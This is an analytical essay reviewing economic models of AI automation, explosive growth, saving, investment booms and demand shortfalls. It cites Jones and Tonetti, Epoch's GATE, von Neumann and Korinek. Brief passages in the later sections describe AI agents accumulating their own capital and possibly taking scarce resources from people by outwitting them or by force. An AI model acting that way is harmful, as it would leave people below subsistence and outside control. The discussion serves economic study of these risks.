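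Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity between tasks on other research instead of estimating it. Studies of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly find values from 0.3 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because those studies also capture firms moving tasks from workers to machines. As further support, Jones and Tonetti cite the share of national income that computers earn, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously. This decline indicates an elasticity below one, but it can't show whether the value is 0.2 or 0.5.

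In 2026, their own choice fell from 0.5 in their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, to 0.3 in the March paper. A later version used 0.2, according to the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026).

### The simulated path

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add a reinvestment loop. The economy spends fixed shares of its output on research and on new capital. Research improves machines faster than it improves people, so machines take over more tasks in both production and research.

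The model is run with two sets of values. One continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, and the other makes machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | History continues | Every industry becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement relative to people | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
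| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not in the main case | Shortly before 2060 |

In the second scenario, growth begins at about twice the actual American rate, so the economy has not been following that path. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a newer set of slides from May, shows somewhat faster growth in both scenarios. If progress everywhere were like progress in computers, growth would reach 13% by 2040.

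Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes in both scenarios. But in the scenario where history continues, these two cases and the main one are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so during that time we could not tell from growth figures alone which one the economy was heading for.

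Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would give a similar forecast if it included faster automation. Most past machines did one job, so engineers had to automate tasks one at a time. A robot that can learn new jobs could take over many tasks at once, and Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers around 2030. Energy and other physical inputs would then be the weak links. Jones and Tonetti expect humans to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 robot race. That delay is evidence against very fast automation, but it comes from a period when engineers built robots for particular jobs.

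### How fast automation must be

Davidson and colleagues conclude that slow tasks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations, though they belong to a different model, can show what "fast enough" means. Once the output of automated tasks is abundant and capital keeps pace,

growth in output per person = h + x/(1 − σ)

Here h is how much people improve at their tasks each year, x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Automation raises output because the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year adds 2.4 percentage points to growth, and adding 30 points would require automating 21% a year.

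If x stays constant, so does growth, and some human tasks always remain. For growth to explode, x must keep rising so that the remaining tasks run out by a finite date. Automating a constant share of all tasks each year is enough to make x rise this way. Suppose people still do 20% of tasks and machines take over two percentage points of the total each year. Machines then take over 10% of the remaining human tasks in the first year, 20% in the sixth, 50% in the ninth and all of them in the tenth.

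According to ChatGPT's figures, machines took over about 0.9 percentage points of all tasks a year between 1950 and 1975, 0.7 between 1975 and 2000, and 0.4 between 2000 and 2023. If the pace held at 0.4 points, they would take over the remaining 19% in about half a century. Although the pace has slowed, the percentage of *remaining* tasks taken over each year has stayed roughly constant, which is what the formula requires for steady growth.

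In Jones and Tonetti's model, whether x rises depends on how much growth comes back from research. Research budgets grow at the same rate as total output, g. The loop sustains itself if the resulting growth, h + x/(1 − σ), is larger than the growth that paid for it. Rearranging gives a condition on the speed of automation:

x > (1 − σ) × (g − h)

Machines must take over the remaining human tasks at a yearly rate above (1 − σ)(g − h), where g is the growth rate of output and h is the rate at which people themselves improve. With Jones and Tonetti's values of 3% for g, 0.5% for h and 0.3 for σ, the threshold is 1.75% a year. They estimate the actual rate at 1.7%, just below the threshold. In the computer-like scenario the rate is 4%, well above it.

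The economy's past rate is therefore too close to the threshold to tell which side it is on, especially since the estimate comes from ChatGPT's judgements. The threshold would also change with the elasticity, to 1.25% if the elasticity were 0.5 and 2% if it were 0.2. Even a rate just above the threshold would not make growth explode soon, since income takes about 40 years to become infinite even in the computer-like scenario.

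Measuring the same list of tasks every year would give better evidence, because it would show whether machines take over a rising percentage of those that remain. AI's share of national income could also help. That share should fall, as the share of computers did, if AI's output gets cheaper faster than AI spreads to new tasks. If the share keeps rising while AI's prices fall, automation is probably spreading faster than prices are falling. Spending on data centres can't replace this measure, because companies can invest long before they earn anything.

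Tadepalli notes that nobody has agreed on how to measure the automation of AI research. Counting AI researchers is not enough, because running more copies of a system does not enable it to do tasks beyond its ability. He objects to models in which enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model.

### Experiments

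Some research may stay slow even if AI can do all the thinking. Suppose each improvement to a battery takes a year to design and a year to test. If AI reduces the design time to zero, improvements come every year instead of every two years. The rate of progress doubles, as output did in the two-task example, but making AI better at design can't raise it further.

Reinvested profits can pay for more tests at once, but they can't make a year-long test finish sooner. To see how much parallel tests help, suppose a company tests many candidate batteries for a year and keeps the best. The candidates' improvements over the current battery follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1%, so most are small and a few are much larger.

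| Candidates tested at once | Average improvement per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 1.8 million | 15% |

Spending 1,000 times as much makes progress 7.5 times as fast, but doubling the pace again takes another 1,800-fold increase in spending. If the whole economy worked like this and spent a fixed share of output on tests, growth would accelerate but never become explosive. Extra spending would help more if a few candidates were vastly better than the rest, since a wider search would be more likely to find one.

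AI could also replace some experiments. AlphaFold, which Jones and Tonetti mention as an example of automated research, predicts the shapes of proteins that laboratories could take months or years to determine. Cunningham and colleagues note that higher output can pay for more computing power and data collection in AI research, where experiments run on chips. It is less clear how more money could shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

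### Data from real use

If a household robot has a dangerous fault that appears once in every million hours of use, 1,000 robots running all day will reveal it about every six weeks, and a million robots will reveal it about once an hour. More robots produce more data, so learning from use speeds up as sales grow, but better software alone does not put more robots into homes.

A company could use its profits to build robots just for testing, which would help find faults that depend on total hours of use. The extra robots would not help with a part that fails after five years, unless engineers found a reliable way to age it faster.

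Data about people are even harder to multiply. A company can pay more people to try a product, but the number of people is limited, and each has 24 hours in a day. If research on medicines, teaching or care needs evidence of how people respond over months or years, the supply of that evidence grows with population and time, however much the owners of AI reinvest.

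## Who pays for the expansion

Automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines and AI, and the two groups may save very different shares of their income. This shift could speed up growth or slow it down, even if the technology stayed the same. Many growth models leave out this effect because they fix the saving rate, at 20% or 30% of output, say, while machines take over the work.

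### Saving from wages and saving from machines

Edhan and Hellman divide income into three kinds. Workers earn wages, owners of ordinary capital earn profits, and owners of artificial labour earn payments for the tasks their AI systems do. Each kind of income has its own fixed saving rate.

The economy reaches breakaway once saving from profits and AI income covers the investment that automation needs. Part of that investment replaces whatever wears out, including machines, AI systems and the AI tools that make people more productive. The rest pays for automating more tasks at a required pace.

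The figures in this example are invented. Workers save 10% of their wages and owners save 40% of their income.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 35 |
| Profits and AI income | 40 | 60 |
| Output | 100 | 95 |
| Saving from wages | 6 | 3.5 |
| Saving from profits and AI income | 16 | 24 |
| Investment that automation needs | 20 | 22 |

At first, total saving of 22 is enough only because workers contribute 6. The owners alone would be 4 short. After automation, the owners save 24, which is 2 more than they need. The economy has reached breakaway even though it produces 5% less.

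Owners' saving changes for two reasons. The fall in output would have lowered it from 16 to 15.2 if owners still received 40% of income. But they gain 22 of income that would otherwise have gone to workers, which adds 8.8 to their saving.

Output can fall in Edhan and Hellman's model because automation must advance at the required pace whether or not it is worthwhile. If there is too little artificial labour compared with the human workforce, automating another task lowers output. Firms that automate only when it cuts their costs would avoid this, so breakaway with falling output is possible but not especially likely. Edhan and Hellman give no estimates of real saving rates or investment needs, so we can't use their theory to judge how close any country is to breakaway.

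Each saving rate also applies to a kind of income, whoever receives it. If a worker's pension fund owns shares in an AI company, any saving from the dividends counts as saving from AI income. So workers could still pay for part of the expansion after breakaway, from their dividends instead of their wages.

### Whether breakaway lasts

An economy that has reached breakaway can lose it if the owners' saving only just covers the investment needed to continue, and a further step in automation raises that investment by more than it raises their saving.

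Paying for further automation can get harder as automation proceeds. In Edhan and Hellman's simplest version, the cost of automating another percentage point of all tasks is inversely proportional to the share that people still do, so it is five times as high when people do 10% of tasks as when they do 50%. There is also less wage income left to shift to the owners. In the example, workers still earn 35, and moving all of it would add only 14 to the owners' saving.

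Suppose the next round of automation leaves output at 95, moves another 10 from workers to owners, and raises the investment needed from 22 to 30. The owners now save 28, which is 2 less than needed. Workers save 2.5 out of their remaining 25, which covers the shortfall, so the economy can continue, but it again depends on savings from wages. The investment needed does not have to keep rising like this if the required pace of automation slows as fewer tasks remain, a possibility Edhan and Hellman allow for.

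Adding more artificial labour always increases saving from profits and AI income, though the owners must also maintain the larger stock. If everything else stays the same, extra AI lowers wages when the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace people, is above 1 divided by capital's share of income. That threshold is 3 if capital earns a third. Workers' saving then shrinks as the owners' saving grows. Below the threshold, wages rise and both sources of saving grow.

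Workers may be unable to finance much investment even if the remaining jobs pay well. In the model, a job disappears only once AI does all of its core tasks. If each job has ten core tasks and AI does 90% of all tasks, about 65% of jobs still need a person. When AI does 99% of tasks, fewer than 10% do. As automation nears completion, total wages can shrink along with the number of jobs, so saving from wages may disappear while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

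### Giving up workers' savings early

Edhan and Hellman also ask how much an investor would want to use workers' savings if other finance were always available. Outside money brings extra burdens, such as fees, contracts and having to share information or control. It is also expensive to replace quickly.

Edhan and Hellman show that an investor who plans ahead typically starts to use less of workers' savings while they are still worth having. For example, these savings might provide 6 a year at an extra cost of 4, so they are worth using today. If the investor expects falling wages to reduce the 6 to 1 within a few years while the cost stays at 4, it makes sense to start cutting back now, because giving up all of this money at once later would cost more.

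The investor stops using workers' savings entirely by a definite date if they keep costing at least some minimum amount more than they bring in, and if cutting back does not become too expensive. If the extra cost of each remaining dollar instead shrinks towards zero as the investor uses less, the investor may keep using a little of these savings indefinitely.

### If the owners spend the money

The first example reaches breakaway because owners save 40% of their income. If they saved much less, the same automation could reduce total saving.

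| Owners' saving rate | Total saving before automation | Total saving after | Part that comes from owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22 | 27.5 | 24 |
| 20% | 14 | 15.5 | 12 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 0% | 6 | 3.5 | 0 |

With these incomes, total saving falls if owners save less than 12.5% of their income. If they save 20%, total saving rises but is still too low to pay for the investment of 22 that automation requires.

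*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) warns that smart machines may leave each generation worse off than the one before. In the paper's model, the machines replace young, unskilled workers and make older, skilled workers more valuable. Young people's wages fall, which leaves them less able to save or to invest in their own skills. The next generation therefore starts work in an economy with less capital and fewer skills, which pushes its wages down further. The decline eventually levels off.

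The mechanism is strongest if people save only while they work and spend everything in retirement. All investment then comes from wages, as in the last row of the table, and breakaway is impossible however much AI earns. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that moving income between generations can make everyone better off. A government could, for instance, tax the older people who gain from the machines and give the money to the young.

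*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low and when workers rely heavily on traditional equipment. In some versions of the paper's model, a small improvement in robots leaves people worse off, but a large one makes them better off in the long run.

Whether breakaway happens therefore depends heavily on who owns the machines. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on income from capital, which favours breakaway. But they also cite models in which retirees hold most of the capital and want to spend it soon.

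### Why a lower saving rate may not stop acceleration

Trammell and Korinek argue that falling saving rates cannot by themselves stop growth from accelerating if machines can do all the work and keep becoming more productive. Their argument uses a standard rule for how people who plan ahead spread their consumption over time:

growth of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) / η

Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount the future. The number η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, a person who consumes 1% more values an extra dollar about 2% less. With impatience of 2% and an η of 2, people plan for consumption growth of 2% a year when the interest rate is 6%, 9% when it is 20%, and 24% when it is 50%.

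In a fully automated economy, the interest rate equals what a machine produces each year as a share of its value, ignoring depreciation. If machines keep improving, the interest rate keeps rising, so people plan for ever faster growth in consumption. Those plans are feasible only if people invest enough for output to accelerate too. If machines improve at a constant rate, the saving rate in the model ends up near 1/η, which is half of output if η is 2 and a quarter if η is 4. A lower saving rate makes growth slower at any given time, but growth still accelerates.

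The one exception is when η rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer. They eventually care so little about further consumption that they won't save for it, even at enormous returns.

The rule applies to people, families or institutions that keep their wealth invested. It would not help an economy where everyone spends their wealth in old age, because the young could still save only from wages. But a small group of patient owners could be enough. Suppose they own 1% of all machines and their holdings grow by 20% a year, while all other owners only replace what wears out. After 25 years, the patient owners have 95 times as many machines as they started with, almost as many as everyone else combined. A company that retains its earnings could be such an owner, as could an AI agent with its own earnings.

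### A boom that leaves capital behind

Companies may have to build AI capacity long before it pays for itself. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero 2025, revised July 2026) argues that overoptimistic investors could finance this stage and leave the economy permanently richer, even if they lose money.

In the model, workers spend all their wages and capitalists do all the saving. Capitalists value wealth for its own sake, so the richer they are, the lower the return they accept in the long run:

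required return = ρ / (1 + θ × wealth)

Here ρ measures capitalists' impatience and θ measures how much they value wealth. AI shifts income towards capitalists. As their wealth grows, they accept lower returns, so the economy can sustain more capital.

AI also delays diminishing returns. Once the economy has enough capital to make AI worth deploying, owners can add AI workers along with ordinary machines, so each extra unit of capital earns as much as the last. This continues until AI use reaches a limit, such as the supply of data or power, or the amount of AI that organisations can absorb.

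Together, these forces can give the economy two stable steady states. The next table uses Caballero's illustrative values, which do not come from real data. He reports the two capital stocks, and the other rows follow from his equations.

| | Low-capital economy | High-capital economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Output (low-capital economy = 100) | 100 | 111 |
| Wages (low-capital economy = 100) | 100 | 103.5 |
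| Workers' share of income | 67% | 62% |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |

AI first becomes worth deploying at a capital stock of 1.19, but a unit of capital then earns 0.0890 a year, less than the 0.0904 owners need to keep replacing it. Investors who value capital correctly therefore let the stock shrink back to 1.15. If the stock starts above a threshold of 1.28, correct valuations lead it to 1.53 instead.

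Getting past 1.28 requires investors to overestimate the return on AI capital for a time. Their optimism raises the price of existing capital, which makes it profitable to build more. In the example, overestimating the return by 0.3 percentage points would be enough if the belief never faded. But investors learn from disappointing results, so the initial overestimate has to be larger.

Caballero simulates two booms in which investors initially overestimate returns by five percentage points. In the first, they learn slowly, and their error takes 20 years to halve. Capital passes the threshold before prices fall, so the economy still reaches the high-capital state. In the second, the error halves within a year. Capital never reaches the threshold, prices crash, and the capital stock shrinks back to its initial level.

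Capitalists pay for the boom in both cases. They consume less while they finance the construction and earn less than they expected. Wages never fall below their starting level, because firms add ordinary equipment along with AI and the model has no unemployment. Workers in the model also own nothing that could lose value, but many real workers would share the losses through their pension funds.

The result depends heavily on how capitalists save. If they did not value wealth for its own sake, the economy would normally have only one resting point, and the boom would have no permanent effect. Caballero's proof that the economy cannot reach the high-capital state if valuations are correct also depends on technical conditions that he checks only for this example. The gain is a one-time 11% rise in output, because the model does not include ongoing technological progress.

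The evidence from interest rates is ambiguous. Caballero cites Andrews and Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell around major AI releases. He considers this consistent with lower interest rates in a high-capital economy. But under Trammell and Korinek's rule, investors who expected much faster growth would push long-term rates up, so the fall could also mean that they don't expect it.

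### How much a planner would invest

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy with an imaginary planner who makes every investment decision. The planner maximises the value of a typical household's present and future consumption.

1. The planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on chips and software.
2. The research makes computing cheaper. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better chip designs help only with new purchases.
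3. Some of the compute trains AI. Once AI starts to automate new tasks, each tenfold increase in the largest training run adds the same number of percentage points to the automation share, until AI can do everything.
4. The remaining compute runs AI workers, which add to the human workforce in the tasks that AI can do. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do still hold output back.
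5. Output rises, and the planner has more to invest.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped build the model, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that under the default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Actual AI investment is now approaching $1 trillion a year. The planner spends this much before AI produces much of value because automation is expected to bring such large gains later.

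Potlogea and Ho explain the scale by noting that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture under full automation. That argument fits a private investor better than a planner, because an investor gains when wages turn into AI income, while a planner who counts everyone's consumption gains only if total output rises.

The planner invests this much even though expanding quickly is expensive. *GATE* assumes that the cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, because factories and specialised equipment are slow to build. With an exponent of 3 and an adjustment period of one year, which are values chosen here for illustration, the formula gives these costs:

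| Growth in the stock of chips in one year | Cost compared with buying at a constant price |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times |
| 300% | 7 times |

Chips also lose about 30% of their value each year, so the planner has to keep replacing them. For ordinary capital, the extra cost of fast expansion rises only with the square of its speed. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub calls some of the assumptions about these adjustment costs controversial. If rapid expansion cost more than assumed, the best level of investment would be lower.

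Potlogea and Ho tested two other reasons to invest less. Assuming that AI developers capture only a small part of the benefits of their research barely changed investment in 2025. Adding a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks reduced investment from 24% to about 15% of world output. When they also assumed that workers could not move to other tasks, the world economy still grew by 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks.

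When Epoch AI released its model in March 2025, the default figure for investment in AI was 20% of world output, which Epoch called unrealistic. Epoch is unsure why real investment is so much lower. Investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes, robots may be expensive, or the model may leave out something that investors can see. Epoch concludes that the world may be investing too little in AI. But investment was one of the few results anyone could check immediately, so the mismatch is also evidence against the model.

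The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* didn't believe another default result, world growth of 23% in 2027, and Potlogea and Ho agree that it is far too high. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that the model ignores regulatory, legal and social obstacles. Golub adds that AI research can harm people who have no say in it, for example through biological hazards or political instability, so it isn't obvious that companies do too little of it.

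Other omissions make the growth figures too low. The model leaves out AI's contribution to research outside computing, partly because including it would often produce unlimited consumption, which is hard to handle in the planner's calculation.

The model has only one typical household, so it cannot show how shifting income from workers to owners affects saving. When AI replaces a worker, the lost wages return to the same household as income from AI, and the planner decides how much of it to invest. In a real economy, 24% of output would have to come from particular people, such as taxpayers, savers who expect a return, or owners of AI companies.

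## Machines as customers

An AI owner who spends the income from it on chips is a customer of the chip makers, just as a worker who buys bread is a customer of a bakery. Firms could therefore sell everything they make even if most people earned little, as long as the owners of AI bought enough machines. In the extreme case, an economy would produce only inputs for further production.

### Goods that make each other

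The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, worked out how fast such an economy can grow. He first presented the model at Princeton in 1932. In the model, industries make goods from one another's products, and doubling all inputs doubles output. Land, labour and other natural inputs can expand without limit, and producers reinvest all income beyond their workers' necessities.

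A worker's food is then an input like a machine's electricity. *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu* (Kurz and Salvadori, 2004) compares this with the classical economists' view that growth itself generates the workforce, so labour cannot limit growth. That is a strong assumption about people, but it fits AI agents because an operator can copy them by adding compute.

Suppose the only goods are chips and energy, and making a unit of either uses up 0.4 units of each. Making 100 units of each takes 80 chips and 80 units of energy. If producers use all 100 units of each as inputs, they make 125 of each the next year, so the economy grows by 25% a year. Nobody consumes anything, but every unit has a buyer because each industry needs both goods. If people consume a tenth of output, 90 units of each remain for production. Next year's output is 112.5 units of each, so growth falls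 to 12.5%.

Real chips last for several years. Von Neumann handled durable goods by counting a used one as a separate product that production yields alongside whatever it helped to make.

Machines can buy everything only while all the goods they need can expand together, which depends on natural inputs being unlimited. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) identifies the bottlenecks as the goods with the smallest feasible growth factor. Suppose a shortage of sites for power plants limits growth in energy output to 5% a year. Chip output cannot grow faster than that for long, because every chip takes 0.4 units of energy. To make 105 units of each good next year, producers need only 84 of this year's 100. Unless someone buys the other 16 for another use, the good is in excess supply, and in von Neumann's model its price falls to zero.

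### What happens to ownership

Chips and energy take the same inputs in this example, so they have the same price, say $1. A producer spends 80 cents on inputs and sells the result for $1 a year later, a return of 25%. The return equals the growth rate, and von Neumann proved that this holds for any number of goods and production methods. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* gives a short derivation:

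1. All of this year's output becomes next year's inputs, so output is worth 1 + g times the inputs that made it, where g is the growth rate.
2. Competition leaves no profit after interest, so output is also worth 1 + r times those inputs, where r is the interest rate.
3. Therefore r = g.

Because of this equality, owners who reinvest all their income keep the same share of the economy. If they consume part of their wealth each year, their share falls at that rate. At 3% a year, it halves in about 23 years, however fast the economy is growing.

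The equality holds only when the economy grows as fast as it can, which leaves almost no room for other owners to consume. Morishima (1960), in *Economic Expansion and the Interest Rate in Generalized von Neumann Models*, added consumption to the model. If workers spend all their wages and owners consume a fraction c of their income from capital, then, as HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* shows,

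r = g/(1 − c)

Suppose the owners are the people who consume a tenth of output in the example. They earn 20 on every 100 units of output and consume 10, so c is one half. The interest rate is still 25%, but growth is only 12.5%. If a group consumed 3% of its wealth a year, its share of total wealth would now rise by about 8% a year.

People therefore lose share only to owners who consume less than they do. These owners might be companies that retain all their earnings, in which case wealth would shift towards their shareholders. They might also be AI agents that own property and spend only on inputs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a "dual" economy in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate their own capital in parallel. In this economy, growth accelerates, the human share gradually vanishes, and the AI systems receive the gains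 from the acceleration.

A shrinking share can still grow in value. In the economy growing by 25% a year, the group whose share halves in 23 years ends up 84 times as rich. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even a minute share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. It objects that food and other essentials might stay scarce while competing uses drove up their prices, and cites the role of biofuels in recent famines.

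Land for housing shows how both can be right. If its supply is fixed and rents remain a constant share of income, rents rise as much as the economy, 169-fold in 23 years. The group can then buy 84 times as many chips as before but rent only half as much land.

### People and machines as two populations

Scarce resources such as land and energy are central to the framework in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), which describes people and AI agents in the same terms. Both supply work and use part of output to maintain themselves, improve or multiply. People use food and housing, and agents use chips and electricity. Together they use everything the economy produces.

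Korinek's "absorption frontier" consists of all the combinations of people and machines that an economy can sustain indefinitely. The following example uses numbers that are not his. Land is fixed, and output is

Y = 10 × √(people + q × machines)

where q is the number of people whose work one machine can do. Each person and each machine absorbs one unit of output a year. Without machines, the economy sustains 100 people.

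| Machines | People sustained if q = 1 | People sustained if q = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 67 | 33 | 133 |
| 100 | 0 | 130 |
| 200 | – | 100 |
| 300 | – | 54 |
| 400 | – | 0 |

If a machine does only one person's work, every machine takes the place of a person. When there are 100 people and no machines, an extra worker adds half a unit of output, because land is limited. A machine therefore has to do more than two people's work to produce the unit it absorbs. If it does four people's work, each of the first 67 machines produces a surplus that supports more people. After that, an extra machine adds less output than it absorbs, and machines compete with people even though each one still does four people's work.

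In the last row, 400 machines produce 400 units and absorb all of them. Korinek concludes that a machine-only economy like this is feasible. He notes that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness, and gives computer viruses as an example.

Technology determines the shape of the frontier but not where on it the economy ends up. Within a market, that depends on how much property the agents start with and how fast they accumulate more. They might accumulate it faster than people by being more productive or more patient. Outside the market, they could gain resources by outwitting people or by force. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* summarises Korinek's concern that superintelligent machines or artificially enhanced humans could take so much of the scarce resources that ordinary people fall below subsistence. Korinek's suggested remedies include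 guaranteed subsistence incomes, property rights reserved for humans, and steering technological progress.

The people counted in the frontier receive only what they need to survive. Most people in rich countries have far more than that, so they would probably notice competition from machines as higher land and energy prices long before their population fell. If every input could expand, as von Neumann assumed, productive machines could multiply without taking anything from people.

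### When wages fall before investment rises

Even if machines could eventually replace human customers, they might not do so in time. A layoff reduces a worker's spending almost at once, while a new chip factory or power plant takes years to build.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why firms would keep automating if they lose customers as a result of layoffs. If a worker earns $100 and an AI system does the same job for $30, the firm saves $70 by replacing the worker. If other income replaces 30% of the lost wage and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 of sales. In an industry of seven equal firms, the firm that laid off the worker bears only $5 of that loss, and its rivals bear the other $30.

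Each further job is harder to automate than the last, which stops firms from replacing everyone. In one illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, each of seven firms automates 65% of its jobs, although they would earn the most if they all stopped at 35%. Automation adds about $1.60 to profits for every $100 of original wages, compared with $6.10 at the lower level. A firm that held back on its own would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs.

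The shortfall arises because the owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and the model has no investment. Firms make the same quantity no matter how many workers they replace, and the price drops until they have sold it all, so revenue falls.

In an extension of the model, owners spend part of their profits on the industry's products, which has the same effect as buying machines from the industry would. If owners spent half of their profits this way, the firms in the example would automate 61% of jobs instead of 65%. If all jobs were equally easy to automate, that spending would fully offset the lost sales.

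A basic income raises sales but doesn't change firms' incentive to automate, because they get the extra sales whether or not they lay people off. Fully replacing displaced workers' wages would close the gap between 65% and 35%. The paper instead recommends a tax of $30 on each automated job, equal to the loss that falls on rivals, which would also close the gap.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a bigger problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in the others. But such a model would also include the industries that owners spend their profits on, such as chip making and construction.

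Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models a whole economy in which lower wages reduce demand, weaker demand squeezes profit margins, and firms respond by automating faster. New kinds of human work can stop this spiral if they appear quickly enough. Demand falls because the model assumes that people spend a much smaller share of their capital income than of their wages. If they spend 80% of wages, for instance, the model assumes they spend only 20% of capital income. A fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 30% would then reduce consumption from 56% of output to 38%.

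Chen calls one consequence "Ghost GDP". A February 2026 essay made the phrase widely known and, Fortune (2026) reports, imagined output that "never circulates through the real economy". Chen's formula for how fast money circulates counts consumption and government transfers but not investment. A company that buys chips for a data centre also pays the chip makers, their suppliers and their staff, so leaving out investment partly assumes the conclusion. In the example, extra investment equal to 18% of output would be enough to replace the lost consumption, and transfers from owners to workers could also replace it.

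Chen acknowledges that AI could also lower prices, so people could buy as much as before on lower wages, but mortgage payments wouldn't fall with prices. For a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments, Chen calculates that a permanent 20% loss of income would raise the yearly risk of default from 2.1% to 18.1%. A wave of defaults could do lasting harm even if investment later made up for the lost consumption.

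There is little evidence so far that such a spiral has started. Chen points out that the average dollar in the US money supply changed hands 2.19 times a year in 1997 and 1.41 times in 2025, but this decline began long before today's AI. Between 2019 and 2023, wages grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, but this was also true between 2015 and 2019, and the difference between the two periods is not statistically significant.

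### How much investment would fill the gap

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas looks for conditions under which AI would shrink the economy. His essay begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. After machines take over all the work, the workers earn nothing and the owners buy 200 units a day. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but nobody would buy the other 9,800.

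In a numerical version, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. AI cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 5% and lowers prices by 30%, but people want only slightly more at the lower prices. GDP falls by almost 48%. Imas gets this result by assuming that demand alone determines output and that investment is fixed at zero, so none of what owners save returns as spending.

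He then adds investment, which starts at 15% of output. If that percentage stays the same after AI takes over, output falls from 100 to 37. Extending the calculation to other rates of investment gives:

| Investment as a share of output | Output that firms can sell (100 before AI) |
|---|---|
| 15% | 37 |
| 30% | 49 |
| 40% | 63 |
| 50% | 87 |
| 53.5% | 100 |
| 60% | 139 |

Purchases of machines could therefore remove the whole shortfall only if they took up more than half of output. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments. Interest rates would have to fall to encourage so much investment, and there is a limit to how far they can fall.

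Yet in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, households save and invest 56% of output. Firms in Imas's model invest according to the demand they expect, so they build few machines if they expect few customers. But in Korinek and Suh's economy, machines can make more machines, so each one keeps earning 40% a year after depreciation, however little people consume now.

That return attracts investment only if someone wants the proceeds. Korinek and Suh's households invest because they want to consume more later. Caballero's capitalists would invest because they value wealth for its own sake, and AI agents might invest because someone had designed them to expand. Owners who would always have all they wanted, and who did not care about wealth itself, would have no reason to invest at any return.

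Imas answers the question in his title with "Probably not". GDP would fall only if labour's share of income collapsed, the owners wanted almost nothing more, and governments did not react. He expects people to keep finding new things to want. He also favours a sovereign wealth fund that would give every citizen an unsellable stake in AI capital. In his version without investment, the fund would have to pay out about 52% of national income to keep GDP at 100, if people spent the payments as freely as wages.

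### Growth without beneficiaries

Investment counts towards GDP, so national accounts would show growth of 25% a year in the chip and energy economy even if nobody consumed anything. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes that an economy run by AI should instead aim to increase what people buy, weighted by its price. Goods that firms sell to one another would count only if they helped produce something people bought. By this standard, the 25% growth would be worthless unless people eventually consumed some of the output.

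Reinvesting everything for a time may still be good for people. After 20 years, the economy that reinvests everything is 87 times its original size, while the one where people consume a tenth of output is 11 times. If people in the first economy then started to consume a tenth, they would get about eight times as much each year as people in the second. *Von Neumann's growth model* mentions "turnpike theorems", which show that the best path for an economy often runs close to the path of fastest growth. So for years it could be hard to tell from production alone whether an economy was saving for people's future or had stopped serving them.

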